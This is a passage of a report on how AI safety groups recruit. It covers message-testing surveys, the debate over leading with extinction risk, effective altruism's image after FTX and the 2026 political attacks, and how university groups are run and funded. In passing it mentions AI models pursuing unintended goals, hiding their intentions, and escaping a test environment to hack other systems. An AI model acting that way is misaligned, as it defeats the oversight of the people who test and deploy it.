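- In a survey of about 1,400 American adults, each person saw either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. For AI, the moderate version spoke of making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one of threats that could cause human extinction. People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, though the gap varied a lot between causes.
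- About 2,100 American adults rated nine ideas, seeing the name, a description or both. Longtermism did worst overall, and unlike most of the others it gained little when people read what it meant.
- About 1,200 British adults compared broad ideas with specific causes. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of global catastrophic risk came top, effective altruism came slightly lower, and longtermism came last by a wide margin. In a straight choice, about 70% would have preferred the next-lowest item.

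Traders on a prediction market wrongly expected the British public to prefer "effective giving" and "effective altruism" to the risk-related causes. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust recruiters' intuitions, including the intuition that ordinary people find AI safety strange.

Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into the results. It had described longtermism as a view about a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", and a different description might have done better. One comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* cites an earlier Rethink test in which educated members of the public liked longtermism about as much as existential risk, while messages about AI did less well. The two results may differ because of wording, audience or the years between them. Still, AI safety recruiters have no obvious reason to start with the less popular idea.

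Messages about existential risk can do badly too. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to existential risk, ranking it fourth of the six themes.

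Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for voters who would press governments to regulate AI, and the average reaction matters for that purpose, but a recruiter needs a handful of unusual people. Suppose 1,000 students see two posters. The first pleases 600 and leads two to change career, while the second pleases 300 and leads five to change career. The first poster would score better in a message test, but a recruiter should choose the second. Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote, where they observe that warnings of mortal danger did move people already in AI safety, who seem to be unusual in this respect.

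Warnings of catastrophe can raise concern. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot with 100 people, 79% reported being more concerned after spending about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Only 21% were "much more concerned", though, and people who have just read a warning may say they are worried because they think they ought to be.

Many people need little warning about the risks of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls, around 60% of the population say they are concerned that humans could lose control of AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes an older survey in which 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems were more important, and many of them named climate change.

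People who tell a pollster they are concerned about AI may not be very concerned, though. In a five-country survey in June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Still, if most students have already heard that AI could kill them, a recruiter adds little by repeating it. Fewer will have heard that they could do something about it and that the work is open to people like them.

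### "AI Safety for Everyone" and its critics

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) makes the best-known argument against recruiting people by appealing to existential risk. It argues that treating AI safety as a project to prevent human extinction may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that safety only concerns extreme scenarios, and turn people who doubt those scenarios against safety measures in general. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Tech Policy Press), Kasirzadeh adds that a narrow focus sidelines the engineers who repair today's unreliable systems.

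To show how broad AI safety research is, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential works and kept 383 after screening. These covered eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some of their training data are mislabeled. Much of the rest concerned monitoring, attacks on models and the safe control of learning systems. Only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering that already protects aircraft and power stations. They want researchers to keep studying existential risk but stop treating it as the purpose of the whole field.

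The review supports part of this. Many researchers work on making AI reliable without mentioning extinction, and a recruiter could reasonably approach them. But the review found such a broad range of work partly because of how it searched. A search for papers on "robust" machine learning returns many about noisy data, whether or not the people who wrote them consider themselves AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they stopped at November 2023 and left out online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Above all, they didn't ask any researchers whether talk of extinction had kept them away. The comments Gates and Burns collected are better evidence of that, though they come from only a few dozen people.

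Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, agree that the field shouldn't confine itself to catastrophe. On their definition, AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on bias and privacy fully counts. But they reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which is close to what Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh propose. A definition this broad would let recruiters welcome almost anyone, but it wouldn't help them decide who gets the last place on a fellowship, since a study of mislabelled photographs and a study of deceptive models would both qualify.

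Häggström (2024) answered a similar complaint in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, a year before *AI Safety for Everyone*. The complaint was that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. He thought the crucial question was whether the danger is real, because if it is, the field has to work on it even if the subject puts some people off. He added that critics who dismiss the danger rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it. This is a good reply to someone who wants the field to drop the subject, but a weaker one to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who can accept that the danger is real and still think it is a poor topic to open with.

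The evidence on distraction favours Häggström. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read apocalyptic warnings remained just as concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as a sign that people who worry about one danger from AI generally worry about the others too. If so, a poster can mention both kinds of harm without one distracting from the other. The experiments didn't test whether existential warnings put people off joining the field, which is the drawback that matters most to a recruiter.

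Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have since suggested a more practical approach. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, which studies present harms. They used a language model to rate how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns. By its ratings, 95.4% of the papers hardly did so, and only 59 contained a serious attempt to connect the two fields. Yet researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recommend starting from such shared problems. A recruiter could easily do this. For example, researchers need to see inside a model both to learn why it rejects loan applications from one neighbourhood and to learn whether it is hiding its intentions.

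### Does a career pitch attract the wrong people?

Many organizers fear that money and prestige will attract people who don't care about safety. Nobody has tested this in AI safety, but economists have run experiments on it in public services. *Self-Selection into Health Professions* (Fedele, Tonin and Wiesen, 2025) discusses three of these experiments, run by Ashraf and colleagues in Zambia, Deserranno in Uganda, and Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi in Mexico.

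| Experiment | What the economists varied | Who applied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues, Zambia | Posters for a new health-worker job promised either a career or a chance to serve the community | The career posters attracted abler but, on average, less public-spirited people | After screening, the career recruits were just as public-spirited and did better work; child malnutrition fell by 25% |
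| Deserranno, Uganda | Candidates for a new job as a village health promoter heard higher or lower estimates of their likely earnings | Higher estimates attracted more people but discouraged the most public-spirited | The most public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better |
| Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, Mexico | Civil-service jobs paid either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month | Higher pay attracted abler people who were at least as motivated | More people accepted the job; the economists did not measure how well they worked |

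The Zambian result is encouraging for anyone who wants to advertise safety as a career. The career posters attracted some people with little interest in serving others, but the selection panels rejected most of them, and the remaining recruits were more able than those from the community posters and cared as much about others. The Ugandan result is a warning about high pay. The job was new, so candidates used the pay to guess what it was like, and concluded that a well-paid promoter must do less for the village. Students who have never heard of AI safety might likewise see a large stipend and assume that the fellowship is an ordinary technology job.

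Medicine suggests that high pay and prestige needn't drive away people who want to help. Fedele and colleagues compared people preparing for entrance tests to medical and healthcare schools in Italy and Austria with school-leavers from the same region who had other plans (998 people in total). Those heading for medicine and healthcare scored higher on a reasoning test and gave away more money in an experiment with real payments. But doctors are already known for helping people, and AI safety doesn't yet have that reputation.

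There are other reasons to be careful with the comparison. A panel in Zambia could learn something about whether an applicant cared about the village, and the health service could later count home visits and weigh children. It is much harder to tell whether safety research has made anyone safer, so an employer may not notice for years that it has hired the wrong person. A safety researcher who mainly wants a career can also take the same skills to a capabilities team, probably for more money, while a health worker with the same motive still vaccinates children. The Zambian approach depended on good screening, which a group leaves out if it advertises careers and then admits everyone.

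### Is it misleading to mention extinction later?

The Buenos Aires organizers don't seem to have set out to trick anyone. One of them explained that they didn't emphasize catastrophic risks much at first, and that the course readings introduced the heavier topics gradually. The physics professor who wanted to reduce bias found AI safety a much larger subject than she had expected, and she kept coming. Most courses begin with what students already know. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a similar order for political messages. In its focus groups, the story that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe.

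Political messages of this kind tell the whole story in one sitting. A course may take weeks to do so, and by then the participants have made friends and turned down other opportunities. Whether the slow approach is honest depends mainly on what the organizers care about. If they think bias is important in itself, a course that opens with bias and ends with extinction is a broad course. But if they consider bias a side issue and advertise it because it attracts people, they are misleading participants, even if every sentence on the poster is true. Organizers can test this by asking whether they would mind a participant reading their planning notes.

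The slow approach can also backfire. A poster about bias may attract the researchers who most dislike talk of extinction, and those who feel tricked will tell their colleagues. Most organizers who have discussed this with each other prefer to mention catastrophe in their advertising.

The other pitches can mislead too. More than 40% of Anthropic's first fellows got jobs there, but someone still deciding whether to apply can't infer their own chances from that figure. A commenter on *AI safety groups should imitate career development clubs* warned that relabeling a standard introductory course as research training would be misleading without much more technical material. A recruiter who tells students that AI will kill them, but thinks the chance is 10%, is also misleading them, and is being less honest than anyone was in the Buenos Aires case.

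Recruiters can be candid in a few words. In early 2025 OAISI, Oxford's student AI safety group, invited applicants to explore the "strategic, technical and governance issues posed by advanced AI systems". That is accurate, but a newcomer could think it described a course on copyright and chatbots. The group could have added "including the risk that they kill or disempower a large part of humanity". A physicist worried about AI bias could still decide to apply after reading that.

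## Deciding whether to be associated with effective altruism

A recruiter who is candid about extinction still has to decide how much to say about effective altruism (EA). Many AI safety groups have founders, advisers or funders from EA, but a fraud and, more recently, attacks by the Trump administration have made it awkward to be associated with the movement.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and much of the money was missing. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. He had publicly promoted EA and was for a time its most famous donor. The FTX Foundation, which people in EA had expected to become one of the movement's biggest funders, shut down. Any later decline in EA therefore has at least two possible causes. People may have thought worse of the movement,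 or it may have had less money to spend on attracting them.

### How much the scandal hurt

Most outsiders barely noticed. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (June 2023) summarizes the early surveys, and Rethink Priorities polled the public again in 2025.

| Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University students who had heard of EA | November 2022 to February 2023 | 13 of 233 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
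| American adults who had heard of EA | Early 2023 | About 99% did not mention FTX |
| Organizers of university EA groups | May 2023 | Average worry about their group's image on campus was 3.8 out of 10 |
| EA members | December 2022 | Satisfaction with EA fell by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10 |
| American adults who had heard of EA | February to April 2025 | 65–70% felt positive and 20–28% negative |

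The student figure probably understates the damage from FTX. Interviewers asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had heard of it, so a student who first met EA at a club fair and later came to dislike it because of FTX might not have mentioned the scandal. One reader suggested asking people directly whether they had concerns about EA. Still, the organizers' answers also suggest the damage was small. Only two of them mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

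Most American adults have probably never heard of EA, so they can't hold the FTX scandal against it. In the 2025 poll of about 5,600 adults, 12% claimed to have heard of EA, but Rethink Priorities estimated that only 1–2% actually had. About 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink Priorities had made up. Among people who clearly understood what EA was, those who also knew about FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who didn't. This comparison rests on only a few dozen people, and people who follow financial scandals may differ from others in many ways. The share of adults who had heard of FTX fell three points from the year before, to 16%.

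But recruiters don't spend much time with average adults. *Pulse 2024*, an earlier report from the same polling project, suggests that awareness of EA at elite American universities could average more than 10%, so a campus group there would regularly meet people who have heard of it. There is less evidence about machine-learning researchers and government staff. The 2023 summary repeats claims that FTX had especially alarmed people in policy, but it doesn't survey them.

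EA members reacted much more strongly. In Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, around half of respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organizations, its leaders and its community. Over 30% had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with EA. Some of the move away from the EA name may therefore have come from embarrassed insiders who overestimated how much everyone else cared.

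People's behavior after FTX collapsed looks worse for effective altruism than their answers to pollsters. The EA newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150 a month in 2023. New pledges to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities were about 70% below the previous year's. These figures reflect both disillusionment and the loss of FTX's money, and 2022 had been an exceptional year, with a large publicity campaign for a book on longtermism.

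The Netherlands had a similar peak. About 291 people completed introductory EA courses through Dutch university groups in 2022, and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. The organizer who reported these figures had heard that students were far less interested in EA programmes but very interested in AI safety ones. But the Dutch national organization had hired two full-time organizers in 2022, and the number of university groups had jumped from 1 to 13. FTX's collapse alone does not easily explain the longer series, which also includes national and online courses.

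| Netherlands | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory EA courses completed | 45 | 402 | 298 | 190 |
| New pledges to give 10% of income | – | 40 | 36 | 56 |

Course completions fell by a larger percentage in 2024 than in the year after the collapse, while pledges rose. Students may have moved to AI courses as more became available.

A group can also lose partners over its association with EA. One university EA group spoke to about 200 people at a club fair, and only one came to attack the movement, calling it a way for the rich to feel good while behaving badly. But another club then pulled out of a joint event that was ready to advertise, because its members had unspecified concerns about EA. A survey of ordinary students would miss this kind of damage, though losing a partner can harm a group far more than one hostile visitor does.

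### Political attacks since 2025

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who documented hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI and traced much of their money to a few donors in EA.

The attacks intensified in September 2026, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. The White House accused EA in a memo of preferring to save "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective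 altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The line mocks EA's interest in animal welfare, so a recruiter associated with EA could have to defend that interest despite having only ever talked about AI.

Critics have also targeted particular organizations. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) attacks METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, partly because its chief executive has supported open borders. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, alleges a premeditated campaign by EA-affiliated researchers, funders and advocacy groups. New members of an AI safety club at Stanford will probably have read it.

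EA also has critics on the other side. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) criticizes the movement for growing too close to AI companies and being too willing to hand the future to AI. A recruiter with EA links may therefore face suspicion both from students who think EA is plotting against the AI industry and from those who think it is secretly helping the industry.

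It is unclear how much any of this has hurt recruitment, because all the surveys above predate the attacks of September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, notes that worry about AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But people can share that worry and still dislike EA. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP (in an article republished by eNCA) that "people are curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York that October. But Robinson's job is to support the movement, and people who attend its conferences are the least likely to have been put off.

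The EA name probably does the most harm in policy work. About 70% of EA's members lean left, according to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites. When Rethink Priorities described EA to people who hadn't heard of it, before the attacks of 2026, 67% of Democrats liked the idea but only 50% of Republicans did. A programme that hopes to place people in Republican offices has more reason to worry about being associated with EA than a machine learning reading group does.

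### Open affiliation, friendly separation and active distance

A group that openly describes itself as part of EA can use EA's materials and contacts without having to explain them away, and it will attract people who want to compare AI with other problems. In the 2025 poll, 57% of those new to EA responded well to a description of it, and only 7% badly. EA can also claim credit for taking AI risk seriously early. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP that it was "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major EA cause, but he now thinks nobody would take the issue very seriously without those pioneers.

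Some members add that people who have benefited from EA ought to say so, because if they all keep quiet, the public will hear about the movement mainly from its enemies. That is fair to ask of someone who runs a large company. The argument is less persuasive for a student club, which has no duty to publicize EA but should tell its own members clearly who is behind the club.

Under friendly separation, an AI safety group has its own name, leaders and programme but cooperates with EA and may take its money. A separate name may draw more applicants. At MIT in 2022–23, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes with similar publicity. The name may not explain the difference, because the programmes also taught different things and ChatGPT had just come out. But the applications show that a group on that campus could fill its courses without the EA label.

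Separation may also help EA's other causes, since someone raising funds for malaria nets gains nothing if donors have to think about superintelligence first. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that a movement that paid for malaria nets is now famous for saying AI will kill everyone, a view that many of its members don't hold. Olvera cites an estimate that the charity evaluator GiveWell has helped save about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Robinson likewise told AFP that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development has received much more money for years.

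The FTX scandal offers a little evidence that causes do better under their own names. The 2023 summary includes a guess, based on conversations with fundraisers, that the scandal had hardly affected donations to specific causes but had done mild to moderate harm to fundraising for EA itself, on top of the loss of FTX's own grants. If that impression is right, a malaria charity and an AI safety group both have reason to avoid depending on the reputation of a movement they share.

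In 2023 some people in EA worried that AI safety would "eat" the movement, and thought AI safety had grown big enough to need its own. Others replied that they had come to AI by asking how to do the most good, and that it would be strange to push them out because of the answer they reached. One also feared that separate conferences and clubs would give people who disagree about AI fewer chances to talk. A joint debate once a term could preserve some of this contact.

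A group can go further and actively distance itself from EA by saying it is not part of the movement, avoiding its events and perhaps turning down its money. This suits people who reject EA's ideas, and it may suit an organization that needs the trust of conservatives or of people who think EA is too close to the AI companies. Turning down EA-linked money is expensive because Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder. A group that drops the EA name but keeps the grants is still connected to EA, though less visibly.

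### How far a separate name protects anyone

A separate name works well enough for a student who glances at a poster, but does little if someone checks the funding, as Weiss-Blatt did. Weiss-Blatt's list of donors includes Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Both have funded a great deal of AI safety work.

Staff and job boards overlap as well. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* supports students who run university groups on AI safety or policy. A student could take part without any interest in EA, but EA's opportunities board advertised the 2025 round and tagged it with "Direct/increased engagement with EA". People also move between funders and companies. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.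 None of this is sinister in a small field, but a critic can easily map the connections.

Some critics apply the effective altruist label to groups regardless of what they call themselves. Sacks attacked Humans First, an AI safety advocacy group, as a campaign by effective altruists to turn conservatives against the AI industry. One member who protested was both a conservative and an effective altruist, which gave Sacks's claim some basis, but one such member is weak evidence that the group is a front. In *EA Safety* (2026), the writer Venkatesh Rao applies the label even more broadly, calling the whole rationalist community (a network of bloggers and researchers interested in clear thinking and AI) the "EA formation".

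Separating from effective altruism protects a group better when it changes more than the group's name. FTX did the most damage when its funding stopped, and a standalone AI safety group that relied on one FTX grant would have been in as much trouble as any EA club. A group with its own bank account, several funders and leaders who don't all know each other has a much better chance of surviving the next scandal, and can truthfully say it is independent.

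### How playing down the connection can backfire

Anthropic's leaders are the best-known example of people actively distancing themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism", and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything". Scribner notes that neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist.

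They are entitled to reject the label, but their answers left out a lot. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, under which people give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were all early investors in Anthropic. Readers soon collected and posted these facts, and some concluded that they could trust the company less on more important matters. An Anthropic employee who identifies with EA joined the discussion and called the quotes misleading on their own, but sympathized with anyone whose words a journalist might take out of context.

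Daniela Amodei later gave a better answer. She compared her position to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don’t have a political affiliation". She still declined the label but admitted the overlap, and some critics of the Wired interview considered this an improvement. Cynics attributed the change to public relations, but this answer would have given them much less to criticize in the first place.

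When people are reluctant to talk about EA's influence, hostile journalists can more easily accuse them of hiding it. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, Orlowski (2026) wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the fallout had revealed EA's influence, which had been "kept well hidden", although much of that influence had been public for years.

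A student group faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a student spends eight weeks on an AI safety course, makes friends with the organizers and then learns from the Stanford Review that an EA funder paid for the pizza. The funding may be harmless, but the student will wonder why nobody mentioned it and what else the organizers left out.

### What a recruiter should disclose

Recruits need to know about connections that could affect the advice they get. These include who pays for the programme, whether EA organizations trained or advise its organizers, and whether the organizers hope to lead people into EA. If a funder has a financial interest in an AI company, recruits should know that too, especially when the programme encourages them to work there. A student weighing an offer from Anthropic might reasonably want to know that an adviser's salary comes from one of its early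 investors.

A few sentences on the group's website would be enough to explain its connection to effective altruism, for example: "We are an independent AI safety group. Most of our money comes from Coefficient Giving, which also funds effective altruist projects. Two of our five organizers became interested in AI through effective altruism. You don't need to agree with it to take part, and some of us don't." The poster doesn't need to include all this, but applicants should be able to read it before they apply, and organizers should repeat it at the first meeting. Anyone who asks "Are you an EA group?" should get the same answer.

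Organizers don't have to publish everyone's moral beliefs. Someone who hires for EA organizations said that several people had turned down leadership jobs because they didn't want strangers picking over their private lives online. A group can avoid this by disclosing its funders and partners while letting individuals describe their own views. People who have left EA can say so, and it helps if they explain what changed.

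Some people will read about a group's funding on its website and decide not to apply. If the group finds that this happens often, it can look for other funders. If it had not disclosed its funding, it would have lost some of the same people later, after spending a term teaching them.

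## Running AI safety groups at universities

Besides deciding what to say about extinction and EA, a group needs a programme that students will come back to every week. Most standalone AI safety groups teach an introductory course each term, offer projects to the keenest students, and encourage the best of those to apply for outside fellowships.

### How a term works

Recruiting starts in the first days of term, when students are choosing clubs. In 2026 the Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, invited students to an interest meeting with free dinner on 26 August and took applications for its courses until 6 September. Posters and club fairs help, but email seems to work best. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, reports that department newsletters worked better than anything else the group tried at the University of British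 Columbia. Organizers at Harvard and MIT also asked members to message friends in their classes, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022).

The introductory course takes up most of the term. At MIT in autumn 2026 it ran for eight weeks, according to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*. Sections of about ten students and two facilitators met over a free dinner to discuss where AI is heading, the evidence that models can pursue goals nobody intended, how that could cause harm, and what researchers and governments are doing about it. There was no homework. At UBC, students read silently for an hour and then talked for an hour. Many groups call this kind of reading group a fellowship, although it pays no stipend.

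Students who finish the MIT course can apply for membership, which gives them 24-hour access to an office, computing power and weekly discussions of new research. Members can also work through ARENA, a coding curriculum that prepares people to reproduce machine-learning papers. Each semester the MIT and Harvard groups hold a weekend retreat with professionals from the field. Some of the 85 people who attended two retreats in 2022 said they were now much more likely to pursue a career in AI safety, though enthusiasm tends to be highest at the end of a retreat.

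Most groups cannot supervise much research themselves, so they refer strong students to outside programmes such as MATS or SPAR. SPAR, which pairs students with research mentors, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, so referred students are far from certain to get a place.

### What the groups took from EA

Early organizers borrowed the format from EA. *AI safety university groups*, a 2022 guide, recommended starting with an introductory reading group because this had worked for about 50 EA clubs. Standalone groups also kept the retreats, free food and one-to-one career conversations.

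University AI safety groups dropped most of the moral philosophy and the comparison between causes, so their courses start with AI. In 2022 the Harvard and MIT organizers pitched their programmes mainly as a way to explore interesting technical problems that were also extremely important.

This kind of course is harder to teach. All but one of the Harvard and MIT facilitators that autumn had done research on their group's topic, and most were doctoral students. It can also require more background knowledge. Harvard's group expects applicants to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to know the basics of how neural networks learn, which would rule out most of the people an EA club hopes to attract.

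### The comparison with EA groups

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who ran Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT's AI safety group, reports in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) that MIT's AI safety programmes received five times as many applications as its EA programmes. The gap was even wider among people with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with top results in international competitions or serious research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, but very few took part in the EA ones. He thought that the pattern was similar, though slightly weaker, at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, and that graduate students and professors also preferred the AI safety groups.

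Jeyapragasan also thought that running an AI safety group makes it easier for organizers to move into safety work later, because they have to learn the subject, while organizers of EA clubs mostly learn how to run an EA club.

All this comes from one organizer's account of groups they had helped build, and it assumes that AI is the most important problem to work on. Jeyapragasan cautioned that the samples were small and that promising early signs might not lead to long-term results. Nobody tracked which careers the applicants chose. If EA applicants were five times as likely as the others to end up in safety work, the two kinds of group would have done equally well. That isn't absurd, since one reader pointed out that people who join EA often stay for years and give it much of their time. MIT's AI safety courses lost students faster than Harvard's.

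*Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (McCurdy, 2023) gave reasons to stay with EA. The successful AI safety groups were about a year old, at top universities, with plenty of money and unusually talented organizers, so they might not last or spread. EA groups had a longer record and also produced people who went into AI safety. McCurdy advised organizers to run whichever group they would run excellently, because a first-rate EA club may send more people into safety work than a mediocre AI safety club. *Why EA community building* adds that if all the best organizers choose AI safety, EA clubs will decline without anyone having decided that they should.

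McCurdy's doubts that the groups would last look weaker now that MIT's group is still running and groups with fewer advantages have filled their courses. The UBC founders hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety in their first year, and 58 people applied for their first course. Jeyapragasan was right that students want these programmes, but it is much less clear how many students go on to safety work.

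### What organizers of 13 groups agree on

In 2024, organizers from 13 AI safety groups pooled their experience. They met in June, and seven groups then wrote up what had and hadn't worked. At a workshop in August, about 15 organizers voted on 21 claims, with a few half votes, and discussed the most contentious ones.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
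| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if that means sounding full of doom | 3.5 | 8 |
| A group should try to work with any AI ethics club on campus | 8 | 0.5 |
| It is fine to hold socials or coworking sessions jointly with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |
| Participants should do the readings during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even introductory courses should include practical work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |

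The first two results seem to conflict, since nearly everyone wanted posters to mention catastrophe, but most didn't want them to be as gloomy as the organizers themselves. The second claim covers both honesty and tone, so some voters may only have meant that a poster needn't be frightening. Harvard's group, AISST, found a reasonable middle course in 2025. Its advertisement, *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online*, called reducing catastrophic risks from AI one of the most important problems of our time, without giving a probability of doom.

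The vote against joint socials supports keeping some distance from EA. Organizers worried that ties to EA would keep away students curious about AI, and that EA's reputation would affect their own. Others saw benefits in working together, especially where the two clubs share organizers, and someone suggested occasional joint events as a compromise. EA clubs are still a good place to find help. The UBC founders looked for their first teammates partly at the campus EA club.

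The question about talent gave the example of a highly motivated person who wants to join a technical course but knows no computer science or machine learning. Most voters would consider admitting that person, while Harvard's prerequisites suggest a stricter policy.

These votes show what experienced organizers believed in 2024, but not whether groups that followed the advice did better. About a dozen people voted on each claim, and all of them had stayed in organizing long enough to attend a workshop about it. The votes therefore leave out organizers who tried the same things and gave up.

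### Growth and money

When the 2022 guide was published, nine university groups had run the standard introductory course. By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups, many of which had begun inside EA clubs. Open Philanthropy funded most of them directly until July 2025, when it handed responsibility for funding them to Kairos, a small nonprofit that had grown out of the Centre for Effective Altruism's work with AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy said it still considered student groups extremely valuable but thought organizers needed more active support than it had given them.

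Kairos provides that support through its Pathfinder programme. According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group gets $500 to start with and then a larger budget, which the organizers draw up with an experienced mentor. Groups without a legal entity pay with a card that has a spending limit, so the money doesn't pass through a student's bank account. EA groups have to apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead. Kairos asks applicants to have a strong interest in AI safety and to know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner.

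Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100, according to Kairos (2026). In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Kairos $50 million for two years, more than fifty times the $886,285 grant that Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists for October 2024. Kairos has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12, and plans to use some of the money for regional organizers who will each look after several groups.

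Student groups are cheap to run. A new group at George Washington University spent a few thousand dollars in its first semester, mostly on things like food, travel and AI subscriptions. If 100 groups each spent $3,000 a term, the total would be about $600,000 a year, so most of the $50 million will go to other things, including SPAR, workshops, a programme to start new organizations, and staff.

Kairos is expanding partly because it now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to start doing valuable work, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. The new figure is Kairos's own and covers only roughly the top 30% of participants in Pathfinder. Some get there faster by dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. That may be right for some of them, but organizers who encourage it are asking students to take a large risk.

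Shared funding also makes the groups more alike than their names suggest. Dozens of student clubs now depend on Kairos, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving and thanks it for "substantially shaping" its strategy. A scandal or a change of mind at Coefficient Giving could affect most of the clubs at once. The George Washington group also has support from the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national network for students interested in foreign policy. The group operates inside the society's campus chapter, and the society gave it official status, an existing audience and part of the group's funding.

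Kairos also funds the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, whose leaders believe that many capable students have never thought of starting a group, or are put off by the time it takes and by having to become "the AI safety person" on campus. They are considering doing some of the early organizing for these students. This should produce more groups, though founders who needed persuading may be more likely to quit.

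### A year at Georgia Tech

Gaurav Sett founded the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative in 2022, and its organizers have since published unusually detailed accounts of their work. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, the latest, by Khire, yix and colleagues, describes a year in which more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety. The organizers call it an outlier.

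| Introductory course, 2025–26 | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn | 150 | about 58 |
| Policy, autumn | 94 | about 22 |
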